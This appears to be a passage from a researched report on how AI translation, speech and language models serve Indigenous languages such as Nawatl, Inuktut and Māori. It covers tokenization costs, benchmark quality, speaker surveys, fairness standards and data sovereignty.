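Google's Nawatl is the Nawatl of the Huasteca, one of the language's four regions. The international list of language codes divides Huasteca Nawatl further into eastern, central and western Nawatl. Google's label for Zapotec is even broader, as it announced a single "Zapotec" though Mexico News Daily counts over 50 Zapotec languages.

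Caswell acknowledges that many languages have no standard form, so Google prioritizes the most commonly used variety. Its Romani is closest to Southern Vlax, which is common online, but mixes in elements of Northern Vlax and Balkan Romani. If the Nawatl model does the same, some of its sentences may combine forms that no single community uses together.

A Central Nawatl speaker reading a translation into Nawatl can see the unfamiliar spelling and vocabulary and decide whether to trust it. But when the program translates a Central Nawatl message into Spanish, it may misread a word and still produce fluent Spanish, so a doctor or clerk who reads only the Spanish has no warning. The sentence-ranking test doesn't measure how often this happens, because it covers Central Nawatl but doesn't involve translation. The translation scores from AmericasNLP 2025 are for Huasteca Nawatl and exclude closed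 products such as Google's. Someone choosing a tool for a clinic in Puebla would therefore have to try it with local speakers.

### What the same text costs in tokens

Companies charge software developers by the token to use their models. They also limit how many tokens a model can take in at once, and this limit is called the context window. Indigenous-language text usually takes more tokens, so the same content costs more and fills more of the window.

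*Inherited Weights* (Câmara, 2026) measured the token premium, which is the number of tokens a text takes in a language divided by the number it takes in English with the same tokenizer. The text was 27 articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which have the same content in every language. With the tokenizer of OpenAI's GPT-4o, the premium was 1.59 for Quechua, 1.79 for Aymara and 2.11 for Guarani, compared with 1.23 for Spanish.

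Suppose a clinic uses GPT-4o to answer questions about a leaflet that takes 1,000 tokens in English, and sends the leaflet to the model 1,000 times. In Guarani, the leaflet takes 2.11 times as many tokens (the tokenization premium), for a total of 2.11 million. In *Measuring the Tokenization Premium*, Roy, Roy and Patel (2026) give GPT-4o's input price as $2.50 per million tokens in May 2026, so the clinic pays $5.28. They estimate the usable context by dividing the context window, here 128,000 tokens, by the premium. The table also gives the time needed to write an answer that would take 300 tokens in English, at an assumed speed of 50 tokens per second.

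| Language | Premium | Cost of sending the leaflet 1,000 times | Time to write one answer | Content that fits in the window, in English tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.00 | $2.50 | 6.0 seconds | 128,000 |
| Spanish | 1.23 | $3.08 | 7.4 seconds | 104,000 |
| Quechua | 1.59 | $3.98 | 9.5 seconds | 81,000 |
| Aymara | 1.79 | $4.48 | 10.7 seconds | 72,000 |
| Guarani | 2.11 | $5.28 | 12.7 seconds | 61,000 |

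Using Guarani instead of Spanish costs one clinic only $2.20 more, which is trivial, but the difference could matter to a service with millions of users. The smaller context window is a more practical problem. It holds about 42% less text in Guarani than in Spanish, so a long document or conversation would have to be cut sooner.

Spanish is a more useful comparison than English for many of these speakers, because it is the language they would otherwise use with the tool. Relative to Spanish, OpenAI's 2024 tokenizer was no improvement over its 2023 one for Guarani or Quechua. Guarani went from taking 2.53 times as many tokens as English to 2.11 times as many, but Spanish improved just as much, so Guarani still took 1.72 times as many tokens as Spanish. For Quechua, the ratio to Spanish rose from 1.20 to 1.29.

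Câmara founded a company that develops language models and argues for locally designed ones, but others can repeat the counts because the tokenizers and texts are public. A bigger limitation is that the declaration is legal prose, which differs from everyday language. Yoruba, a West African language, had a premium of 3.14 on the declaration but only 2.37 on Roy and colleagues' lessons for beginning programmers, which kept many English terms. Spanish loanwords could lower the premium for everyday Quechua or Nawatl in the same way.

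The low premiums Câmara reports for the tokenizer of Tucano, a Brazilian model, are partly due to how badly it splits English. It uses about 56% more tokens for the English text than for the Portuguese, and a larger English count lowers every premium. Guarani had a premium of 1.61 and Quechua 1.21, about 24% below the best of the other six tokenizers. Câmara concludes that a vocabulary built from Portuguese is more efficient for these languages, but that finding needs to be corrected for the English count.

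If Tucano needs 31% more tokens for English than OpenAI's tokenizer, the two use the same number for Guarani. If they use the same number for Portuguese, Tucano needs about 80% more for English and 37% more for Guarani. Câmara has deposited the raw token counts with the paper, and these would show which tokenizer uses fewer tokens.

Câmara did not include Nawatl. Counting tokens per word would be a poor substitute, because a long word replaces several English ones. *The African Language Tax* (2026) reports 1.22 tokens per word in English and between 2 and 3 in Zulu and related languages, or 1.6 to 2.5 times as many. Zulu also has long words, and the declaration took 1.62 times as many tokens in Zulu as in English, at the bottom of that range. Nawatl words are often longer still, so tokens per word could considerably overstate how many more tokens Nawatl needs for the same content.

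Nawatl probably avoids the highest tokenization premiums because it is written in the Latin alphabet. Among languages with few speakers, *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) found much lower premiums for those in Latin script than for those in other scripts. The highest premium, 19, was for Shan, which is spoken mainly in Myanmar and has its own script. Inuktitut written in syllabic characters may therefore need many more tokens than Romanized Inuktitut.

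Developers can reduce these costs by giving a language's script more room in the tokenizer's vocabulary. Most tokenizers in *The African Language Tax* need 6 to 10 tokens per word for Amharic and Tigrinya, two languages of the Horn of Africa, but Google's Gemma 4 needs only 2.8 because its vocabulary has substantial room for their script. Anyone with access to a commercial model's token-counting service can measure how many extra tokens a language needs. *The Invisible Language Tax* (2026) did this with Anthropic's Claude for French and Chinese, and a Nawatl translation of the same text would allow the same comparison.

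### What translators and speakers report

The most detailed accounts of a product in use concern Inuktut. Suzie Napayok, who runs an Inuktitut translation business, tried Google Translate soon after the launch. It translated the English phrase "your hands are tied", meant in the legal sense, as hands that someone has literally tied up, Williams reports in *‘My name is Jeannie and I am from Inukjuak’*. A lawyer's letter containing that translation could confuse or frighten the reader.

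Napayok was nevertheless impressed by the tool, which translates documents, images and web pages. According to Indigenous Watchdog's copy of the article, Napayok found it good for single words but warned against relying on it for more complicated tasks. Jeannie Nayoumealuk, who owns another translation business, made the same distinction. Professional translators have a commercial reason to stress a machine's errors, but they are also among the few people who can spot them.

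Natan Obed, president of Inuit Tapiriit Kanatami (ITK), Canada's national Inuit organisation, emphasised a different benefit. In Radio Canada International's *Inuktut becomes 1st Indigenous language spoken in Canada to be on Google*, he welcomed the tool as a way to make the language relevant and accessible, including to people who don't know it, and called it "reconciliation in action". ITK had advised Google, so his view isn't independent. No translation score measures this benefit, since a person can value seeing the language in an everyday product even when the sentences are clumsy.

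Nunavut's government has published many professionally translated proceedings online, and Cabin Radio's *How Google Translate learned Inuktut* gives them as one reason Google chose Inuktut. A government that works in an Indigenous language produces translated sentences as a by-product, and these are the data that translation systems need most. Nawatl lacks this advantage, although it has about 40 times as many speakers as Inuktut. Google's engineers built a first Inuktut model and then asked ITK about the quality of its translations.

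Microsoft's tools also depended on people who knew the language. For its Inuktitut speech program, the language expert Palluq-Cloutier and her husband, Stéphane Cloutier, checked that all the transcripts matched the recordings and used standard spelling, according to the magazine Up Here. Microsoft describes its partnership with the Nunavut government favourably, and says it includes a store of past translations that the community owns.

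Speakers of better-resourced languages also complain about poor output. In Massey University's *AI speaks English* (July 2026), the computer scientist Surangika Ranathunga reports that Google Translate performs poorly for languages with little text, and that people in Sri Lanka mostly have to rely on such tools. Ranathunga also describes an AI-written maths problem in which a traveller from Britain brings Ceylon tea to Sri Lanka as a gift. Sri Lankan pupils would find the story absurd even if the arithmetic is right. These are an expert's observations about Sinhala and Tamil, not Indigenous languages of the Americas, and they don't include an error rate.

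### Harm that people observed and harm that they infer

Bad translation does the most damage when readers can't check it but have to act on it. *AI and Endangered Languages*, an article from a journalism school, reports that people have used AI translation to cross borders, flee war zones or get medical care, and then found that it was mistranslating. Such reports show that the problem exists, but not how common it is or whether Indigenous languages are worse affected. Estimating that would require a record of the language, tool, original wording and consequences in each case.

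The same article describes one failure that certainly reached Indigenous people. In 2022 the US Federal Emergency Management Agency sent Alaska Natives disaster relief information that they could not understand. The case shows the harm unreadable official text can do, but it isn't evidence of machine error, because an incompetent human translator could produce the same result. Either way, an agency with nobody to read the translation before it goes out won't notice the fault.

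The Inuktut phrase about tied hands is a different kind of evidence, because a translator found the error in a real product but no client acted on it. Low benchmark scores are even less direct evidence of harm. A model with a chrF++ of 22 in Nawatl would probably mistranslate a consent form, but someone would first have to use it for that, and a nurse or relative might catch the mistake. Estimating harm therefore requires knowing how people use the tools as well as how often the tools are wrong.

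In *How well does AI speak your language?*, an August 2026 World Bank analysis, the economist Daniel Gerszon Mahler infers how well AI models work in different languages from data about those languages, without testing any models. He compares the number of people who speak each language with the number of web addresses in it. English accounts for nearly half of all web addresses, while some languages of poorer countries have hundreds of millions of speakers and a small share of the web. Mahler concludes that AI models are often too inaccurate to be useful where information is hardest to get.

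The training experiments support the general link between text and ability. But a count of web addresses can't replace a test in a particular language, as the good Catalan results in Moskvina and colleagues' reading test showed. The analysis is also mainly about large languages, and its case for investment could lead to improvements in how models handle Bengali or Swahili but none in Nawatl.

Developers and public institutes run safety tests to check whether chatbots refuse dangerous requests and respond well to someone in distress. They have published far more of this work in English and other widely written languages than in Indigenous ones, and good results in English may not carry over to Indigenous languages. A model might recognise a mention of suicide in Spanish but miss it in Nawatl, or answer a Nawatl speaker in a language they can't read well.

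Testing for this requires speakers of the language who can write realistic messages and judge the replies. Machine-translated prompts would raise the same doubts as they did in the Inter-American Development Bank's assessment.

### Machine output in Wikipedias and web text

Poor translations can also affect later models. If someone publishes a machine-translated Wikipedia article without correcting the mistakes, a company's web crawler may collect the page and another program may label it as Nawatl. The page then becomes part of the training text for the next model, which learns the mistakes.

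This matters more for a small language because there is less human writing to outweigh the errors. A person who machine-translated a thousand 500-word articles into Nawatl would add half a million words, over two and a half times all the Wikipedia text in π-YALLI. The same amount of text would hardly change English Wikipedia.

On 12 September 2025, the Wikimedia committee responsible for language editions agreed to close the Wikipedia in Greenlandic, an Inuit language with roughly 60,000 speakers. *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia* gives the committee's reasons. Most articles were short or unintelligible. Machine-made text, at first from experimental Greenlandic translators and later from tools such as Google Translate, was often nonsense that could misrepresent the language. The only active administrator, an academic with expertise in Greenlandic, had to find and delete it.

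Machine text was only part of the problem. Over two decades, only one or two Greenlandic users had contributed, and people in Greenland seemed to view the project negatively. An edition with more volunteers might have corrected the machine text. Closing the site can't remove its pages from the training collections that companies have already made.

Some larger editions also contain a lot of text from automated tools. *Convergence in Science, Divergence in Religion* (2026) checked 889 articles from several Wikipedia language editions for signs that a bot or Wikipedia's translation tool had helped produce them. It found such signs in 13% of the articles overall and in 7% or less of those in most European editions, but in 44 of the 106 Swahili articles (41.5%).

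Swahili isn't an Indigenous language of the Americas. The articles covered selected concepts, so the figure doesn't apply to the whole edition. It also doesn't measure quality, since a volunteer may have carefully corrected a translated draft. The check can't detect text that someone pasted in from another program.

Someone has to read the text to judge its quality. *Chi nas dal soch el sent de legn* (2026) reports such a check for Lombard, a regional language of northern Italy. In most samples of web text labelled as Lombard, less than 25% of the examples were usable, while carefully assembled collections were much better. The paper cites a 2022 warning from Kreutzer and colleagues about "representation washing", in which developers can claim to cover a language based on data too poor to help its speakers. A model may therefore have been trained on less real writing in a language than its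 official list of training languages suggests.

Tests can also contain machine-translated text. If a translator starts from Google Translate's output and corrects only the obvious errors, the reference translation will resemble that output. Google Translate will then score well partly because its wording matches the reference, and a better translation from another system may score lower.

Machine-made text isn't always harmful. Dhawan and colleagues' Aymara translation score rose when they deliberately added it. They knew which sentences were machine-written, so they could compare results with and without them. Developers can't easily do that when machine text comes unlabelled from the web.

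The Nawatl Wikipedia should be checked in the same way. The articles that Guzmán-Landa and colleagues include in π-YALLI average only about 45 words, which is very short even for a language with long words. A bot filling in a template could have produced many of them, but so could volunteers writing brief entries, and we can't tell which from the word count. The editing history would show how many came from bots or the translation tool. A Nawatl speaker who read 100 randomly chosen articles could estimate, to within about 10 percentage points, what share are unintelligible.

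## Who decides what is measured and with whose data

Speakers are best able to find faults in a test or tool, but they seldom decide what it is for. *Designing Speech Technologies for Australian Aboriginal English* (2025) notes that Indigenous people are less likely to start a language-technology project, set its goals or control its budget. Whoever sets the goals also decides which mistakes count, and this affects the scores.

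### What speakers want

For *Ethical Considerations for Machine Translation of Indigenous Languages* (2023), Mager, Mager and colleagues put 12 questions to 22 language activists, teachers and community leaders from the Americas. The participants included Nahua (who speak Nawatl), Otomí, Quechua and Maya people. The researchers found them through project websites, social media and personal contacts. They also held longer conversations with a Mixe activist and a Chatino linguist.

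Most participants thought machine translation would benefit their language. They mentioned hospitals, government offices and schools, and some hoped it would raise the language's status. Fifteen approved of translating everyday talk, and 14 approved of translating material on medicine and health. Seventeen said their community had no restrictions on sharing the language with outsiders.

Many also worried about poor translations, especially of cultural terms, and about religion, including ceremonial secrets and sacred songs. Some communities rely on their language to keep assemblies and plans private. An accurate translator threatens that privacy more than a bad one, so a higher translation score is not an improvement for these uses.

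Participants disagreed most about who should own the translated sentences used to train a system. Of the answers, 29.4% favoured the community, 20.6% the speakers who translated the sentences, and 17% the research group. The remaining third or so presumably favoured unrestricted public data. These percentages fit 34 answers from 22 people, so some participants must have chosen more than one option. The options are partly compatible, since a community can own a text and still publish it.

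One participant's comment helps explain the support for public data. The participant distrusted academic institutions because academics and libraries held recordings that the participant's own people had trouble accessing.

Mager and colleagues stress that the 22 volunteers who answered online cannot represent their peoples. Tonja, Balouchzahi and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Progress in Indigenous Latin American Languages*, report a larger survey that compared 27 researchers with 350 paid online respondents. The researchers mainly pointed to a lack of resources, while the community respondents stressed that research leaves Indigenous people out. A weakness of this survey is that the 350 included members of the general public as well as speakers.

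For *What Do Indonesians Really Need from Language Technology?* (2025), Al Kautsar, Susanto and colleagues collected 811 valid survey responses from speakers of 70 languages. On a scale from 0 to 1, respondents rated the importance of information search at 0.86, translation at 0.77 and digital assistants at 0.66. The translation they wanted most was from their own language into Indonesian. About 93% were excited about AI, though the team recruited through professional networks and nearly all respondents already used computers or smartphones every day. The 17 speakers of nearly extinct languages rated translation about a fifth lower than the whole sample.

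People have been much more sceptical when asked about generative AI in teaching. *Should AI be used with the Cherokee language?* (Davin, Dornburg and Francis, 2026) reports a survey of 91 people at a Cherokee celebration in June 2026. Opponents of using generative AI to teach Cherokee outnumbered supporters by four to one. Their most common written objection was the environmental impact of data centres, which no language test measures. They also objected to companies learning from what users type and then charging for the result. One respondent suggested a model that the tribe would train and run on its own servers.

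Six Nations Polytechnic's *Community Grounded Perspectives on AI in Indigenous Language Learning* reports that participants in Ontario would accept AI tools only as a supplement to learning within the community. In Chiapas, Mexico, 15 activists for Mayan languages met in May 2026 and agreed that it was important to pause before adopting AI. According to Rising Voices' *Who decides if and how AI is used?* (2026), they questioned whether to give AI models data in their languages at all, because a language stays alive when people speak it to one another.

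These results may be compatible with the support for translation. An AI translator can help someone deal with a hospital that has no Nawatl interpreter, while an AI teacher may take over something that families and elders want to do themselves. The surveys covered different peoples in different years, so they can't show whether opinion has turned against AI.

Manuel Mager Hois, the 2023 study's lead researcher, returned to these questions in a lecture in Mexico City on 2 September 2026. According to INAH, he argued that digitising a language raises the issue of who produces and keeps the data, who may use it and whether communities can decide. He wants communities to help design the tools and to benefit from them. A translation benchmark covers only one part of what he described as digital survival, which requires that people can write, teach, document, research and translate a language with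 current technology, beyond simply putting it online.

### A benchmark from a Māori radio station

Te Hiku Media, a tribal radio station in the far north of New Zealand, has a large archive of recordings in Māori, many of them interviews with elders. It built a speech recogniser to make the archive easier to use, and then needed a way to test the recogniser. In *Fit for our purpose, not yours*, a paper for the 2024 NeurIPS machine-learning conference, Duncan, Leoni and colleagues explain why they rejected the obvious choice of test and made their own.

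The obvious choice was FLEURS, in which people read aloud translated sentences from FLORES-101. Duncan and colleagues assessed its Māori as they would a student's work. The translator had described heavy traffic as *taumaha*, which means physically or emotionally heavy. They also found mistakes in particles and macrons, the marks that show long vowels, and many sentences that followed English grammar. The text mentioned Māori people only four times, always in connection with their arrival in New Zealand some 800 years ago.

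The recordings added more errors. There seemed to be only four speakers, two of whom had poor pronunciation, and they sometimes misread the text. In one sentence the reader says *kia* where the text has *ka*, so a recogniser that correctly transcribes *kia* is marked wrong.

The team chose the recordings for its own benchmark, Te Taumata, mainly from the archive. One person transcribed each recording and a senior language expert reviewed the transcript, following written guidelines on spelling and where to divide the speech. The most important part, Native Sound, has four speakers born before 1930, who grew up with little English at home. Other parts cover younger first-language speakers, people who learned Māori later, New Zealand English, and conversations that switch between the two languages.

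| | Te Taumata | FLEURS (Māori) |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences | 4,835 | 1,211 |
| Different sentences | 4,588 | 421 |
| Words | 89,277 | 30,794 |
| Different words | 6,402 | 2,033 |
| Speakers | 37 | 4 |

Te Taumata has a clear advantage in number of speakers. The vocabulary figures are weaker evidence, because a longer text contains more different words. FLEURS repeats each sentence about three times, so it has about 10,700 words of distinct text, an eighth as much as Te Taumata. A fair comparison of vocabulary would need samples of the same length.

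The word error rate of Te Hiku's recogniser on the benchmark has fallen from 27% to 10% since the first version. The recogniser has 120 million parameters, less than a tenth as many as OpenAI's Whisper, so an organisation like the Cherokee respondent's tribe could plausibly run a similar one on its own servers.

As the recogniser improved on Native Sound, it got steadily worse on FLEURS. Duncan and colleagues suggest this is because FLEURS has no speech like that in Native Sound, and they take it as further evidence that FLEURS is unsuitable. But the recogniser may also have become worse at formal, read speech. Someone could test this by correcting the FLEURS transcripts to match what the readers said and scoring each version of the recogniser again.

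Te Taumata is biased towards the Māori of the far north, and men dominate its bilingual recordings. The team's figures also imply that three of the four Native Sound speakers are men. If Te Hiku's training recordings come from the same programmes or speakers as the test, its recogniser has an advantage over Whisper that it would not have with speakers from elsewhere.

### Ranking models and meeting a need

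A developer who relied on FLEURS would have chosen an older version of Te Hiku's recogniser than the one the station preferred. Similarly, the Jinghpaw translation model that did better on everyday dialogue did worse on FLORES+. In both cases, the model that scored higher on the general benchmark was worse at the task the developers cared about.

General benchmarks are still useful for comparing a model's performance across languages. FLEURS uses the same sentences in about a hundred languages, so it can show that a company's model is much worse in Māori than in Spanish. Speakers can use such a result to press for improvements, if the test is sound enough to support it. Te Taumata can show whether the archive's transcripts are getting better, but not how a model's performance in Māori compares with its performance in Spanish.

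Native speakers wrote most of Global PIQA, but the organisers set the subject and the common format, so native authorship alone doesn't make it a community test. A community designing its own test would start from a task. For a clinic in Puebla, this might mean collecting typical messages from patients, having local Nawatl speakers judge the translations, and counting a wrong dose separately from an awkward phrase.

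Measures of accuracy may also miss what speakers object to most. A story in Nawatl could get full marks for grammar and still offend its readers. At a Mexico City forum of 47 activists in March 2025, Verónica Aguilar pointed out that AI draws on existing material about Indigenous people, much of it folkloric. Global Voices' *Indigenous digital activists in Mexico assert their self-determination* (2025) quotes Aguilar as conceding that the result might be good for the language, but not for the values it transmits. *Whose Knowledge Counts?* (2026), a study with educators in Hawaiʻi, similarly warns that standard measures of fairness may ignore how a community defines bias.

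### Equal accuracy or a minimum for each use

A simple standard of fairness would be that a tool makes no more mistakes in Nawatl than in Spanish. Public services have a particular reason to adopt this standard. Mager and colleagues note that Mexico and Bolivia recognise Indigenous languages as national languages, which in their view obliges the state to translate its laws and official documents. In *It's how you do things that matters* (2024), the preferred term is "under-served" rather than "low-resource", because it places responsibility on the people who make the technology. If those people are responsible for the gap in accuracy, speakers can fairly ask them to close it.

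Requiring equal accuracy has drawbacks, however. A company could meet the requirement by making the Spanish version worse, which would help nobody. Two versions can also be equally accurate but both unsafe. Insisting on equality before release could deny people a useful tool for years. A participant in Meta's interviews for *No Language Left Behind* (2022) wanted a reasonably usable translator, not a perfect one.

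The alternative is a minimum standard for each use. A tool for searching an archive can make many mistakes and still save time, because the listener hears the original recording. One that translates medical instructions should almost never make a serious mistake. Suppose that a clinic will accept a serious error in at most 1% of messages. If the true rate is 1%, the chance of seeing no serious errors in *n* messages is

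0.99ⁿ,

which falls below 5% at *n* = 299. Speakers would therefore have to check about 300 typical messages and find no serious error in any of them. If the limit is 5%, 59 messages are enough. This is feasible even in a small language, and it requires no parallel test in Spanish.

A minimum standard can become the goal, so a company might meet it in Nawatl and then improve only the Spanish version. The minimum is therefore better for deciding whether a clinic should use a tool now, while the gap between languages is better for deciding where governments and companies should spend money next.

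Equal accuracy across groups of speakers raises the same issue. As Te Hiku's speech recogniser improved on elders, it became slightly worse on younger first-language speakers and bilingual conversation. Duncan and colleagues report that these contemporary speakers are the largest groups and the most likely to use the technology, but they consider the loss acceptable because their community's priority is to restore the native sound. The station saw the change as progress, although an outsider judging it by equal accuracy would have called it unfair.

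### Withholding a weak tool or releasing it with a warning

Mager and colleagues asked participants what they thought of a system with poor translation quality. Judging from the percentages, 12 of the 22 were in favour and 10 against. Opponents feared that learners would pick up mistakes and that the system would distort cultural content. Supporters mostly expected the system to improve.

Participants could choose either to keep the system from the public or to see its progress while helping to correct it. So some of the 12 may have wanted a trial in which speakers correct the system, rather than a public launch with a warning label.

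Developers can reasonably argue that withholding a weak tool also has drawbacks. Speakers who would have used it carefully go without it, and without users the developers don't learn what goes wrong. Some of Meta's interviewees said that seeing their language in a commercial service made them feel seen. People will also type Nawatl into chatbots that no company has approved for the language, so a specialised tool with known faults might replace something worse.

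A warning that a machine translation may be wrong helps only people who can act on it. A translator can correct a bad Nawatl draft, but this is useful only if it is quicker than starting afresh, and a Bhojpuri speaker told Meta's researchers that correcting drafts was not quicker. A nurse who can read only Spanish can't correct the translation, even with a warning above it. The warning also disappears when someone copies the text into a Wikipedia article.

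This favours releasing weak tools in stages. Fluent speakers could use and correct the tool first, and the developer could open it to everyone for low-risk uses once it met the minimum standard for them. A bilingual person would still check each translation of a medical or legal message. The developer should pay the people who make corrections, because they would otherwise be doing unpaid work on a company's product.

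### Data sovereignty and the case for open data

Data sovereignty is a people's claim to decide how data about them, including recordings and texts in their language, are used. It goes beyond personal privacy because the wider community might object to publishing a set of recordings that contains a ceremonial song, even if every speaker in it might agree.

The CARE principles are the best-known statement of what this requires. Their drafters met in Botswana in November 2018, according to ELOKA, an Arctic data service. The Global Indigenous Data Alliance's *CARE Directs Us Home* (2025) dates their publication to 2019. The right-hand column below applies the principles to a hypothetical Nawatl speech test.

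| Principle | General meaning | In a Nawatl speech test |
|---|---|---|
| Collective benefit | Indigenous peoples gain from the data | The town gets transcripts of its recordings, not just a citation |
| Authority to control | They decide how others use the data | The town can refuse a company's request |
| Responsibility | Data users build good relationships and local skills, and support the language | The project trains and pays local transcribers |
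| Ethics | Data users limit harm, now and in future uses | Speakers can mark songs that nobody should publish |

CARE, which concerns the people data come from, complements FAIR, an older set of principles about the data themselves. Under FAIR, researchers should make data findable, accessible, interoperable (usable with other data and programs) and reusable. *In Consideration of Indigenous Data Sovereignty* (2023) explains that Indigenous networks are worried about open-data movements because these movements give Indigenous peoples too little protection.

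The two sets of principles conflict less than people often think. FAIR requires clear conditions of access, not open data, as *Data Findability, Governance, and Community Engagement for Māori Research Data Sovereignty* (2026) points out. A catalogue could list and describe a collection of Nawatl recordings and include a contact for permission requests, without offering the recordings for download.

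Licences put such conditions into practice. Some participants in Mager and colleagues' study suggested Creative Commons licences, which let anyone reuse a work under standard terms. The team warns that these may not be the best choice because they weren't designed for Indigenous needs. They depend on copyright, which normally belongs to an individual author for a limited time, so they fit badly with a story that a whole town regards as its own. The person who grants one also can't withdraw it from people already using the work.

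Under a community licence, a guardian permits particular uses of the data. One example is the Kaitiakitanga licence, named after the Māori word for guardianship. *Big Tech Colon-AI-lism* (2026), an episode of the podcast Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000 with Te Hiku's chief technology officer, Keoni Mahelona, lists the licence among its references. Mager and colleagues also recommend a set of labels that communities can use to state their permissions. Licences and labels do not block web crawlers, and a small community can rarely afford to sue, so keeping recordings off the public web is often the only reliable control.

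Open-data researchers also have a good case. Meta released its translation models and data so that others could examine them and avoid repeating the work. The organisers of AmericasNLP 2025 built their best translation system on Meta's model, which they could not have done with a closed one. *Pearl-Chat* (2026), a project for the Ugandan language Luganda, uses an open licence so that local-language resources remain accessible and editable for future generations. Te Hiku itself built its speech recognisers with open software from Mozilla and Nvidia.

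Critics reply that equal access doesn't bring equal benefit. A large company can train a model on a free collection of Nawatl text the day it is released, while the people who wrote the text may lack the computers and engineers to do so. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) argues that talk of leaving no language behind can help sustain the exploitation of data workers under the guise of preserving their culture. The paper describes a risk rather than a measured outcome, and Meta's free release is a poor example of a company keeping the benefits to itself. The objection applies more strongly to a company that collects speakers' sentences and sells access to the result.

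Respecting consent can also make a model less capable. Mager and colleagues recommend avoiding the Bible in large multilingual experiments unless researchers consult the communities, because missionaries used translation to change Indigenous cultures. They describe a conflict over a translated Bible in Zoquipan, the first author's community. But religious texts make up over half of π-YALLI, and Meta used an audio Bible to train its speech model in Western Sierra Puebla Nawatl. Removing such texts everywhere would leave much less training data, and many Nawatl speakers are Christians who might not want them removed.

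### Public and guarded test sets

Te Hiku does not publish Te Taumata. Duncan and colleagues made it mainly for their own language community and want to protect that community's sovereignty, though they invite other researchers to contact them and collaborate.

A public test lets speakers check a company's claims without asking anyone's permission, and lets independent researchers find mistakes. Anyone can check the small Nawatl sentence-ranking test this way because its makers put it online. Outsiders can't check the fall from 27% to 10% on Te Taumata or look for errors in its transcripts.

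Public test items can end up in a model's training text and inflate its score. Publication can also spread mistakes. Duncan and colleagues object that anyone can reproduce the faulty Māori in FLEURS. When elders are identifiable in recordings, they or their families may not accept a stranger using their voices to build a product.

A guardian could keep the recordings and test other people's models on its own computers. It would publish the scores for each group of speakers, the transcription guidelines and a few sample items that the speakers have agreed to release. An outside Māori expert could check a random sample of transcripts under a confidentiality agreement. This would give up some reproducibility, but much less than keeping everything secret would.

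The arrangement works for downloadable models such as Whisper. To test a closed model, the guardian would have to send recordings to the developer's servers, which it may want to avoid. It could ask for a contract that forbids keeping or training on the recordings, or make a separate, less sensitive test for closed models. The separate test is probably more realistic for a small radio station.

### Who can speak for a language

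All these proposals require someone to give permission, and many languages have no single body that can give it. Mager and colleagues found that some communities require a permit from their governing body, while others have no central authority. Only one answer in their study called for official permission, but most participants wanted community members involved in the research. One participant wrote that "no one has the right to restrict the spread of the language".

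That participant is right about the language as a whole. A town can't stop its neighbours from publishing in Nawatl, and speakers of its 29 or 30 varieties could never agree on a common policy. Data sovereignty is easier to defend for particular recordings and texts, which come from identifiable people. A project that records speakers in one Puebla town should ask them and the town's authorities for consent, which would not cover recordings from the Huasteca.

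Speakers of different varieties of a language can also want different things. In Al Kautsar and colleagues' survey, speakers of one Javanese dialect cared more about digital assistants and less about translation than speakers of two others. A Moroccan Arabic speaker warned Meta against favouring one form of Arabic. One of Mager and colleagues' participants feared that the number of varieties would make a project unprofitable and lead experts to standardise the language. The participant called standardisation a tremendous mistake.

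Developers can answer that a tool for every variety may never exist, and that a shared written form has helped other languages get schoolbooks and software. Speakers may decide to adopt one for those reasons, but a test that marks one town's spelling as correct and another's as an error takes that decision away from them. Developers can avoid this by naming the variety a benchmark covers, accepting the spellings its speakers use, and reporting separate scores when it covers more than one. People in New Zealand's far north didn't need the rest of the country to agree before building Te Taumata, and Duncan and colleagues plan to add other dialects.
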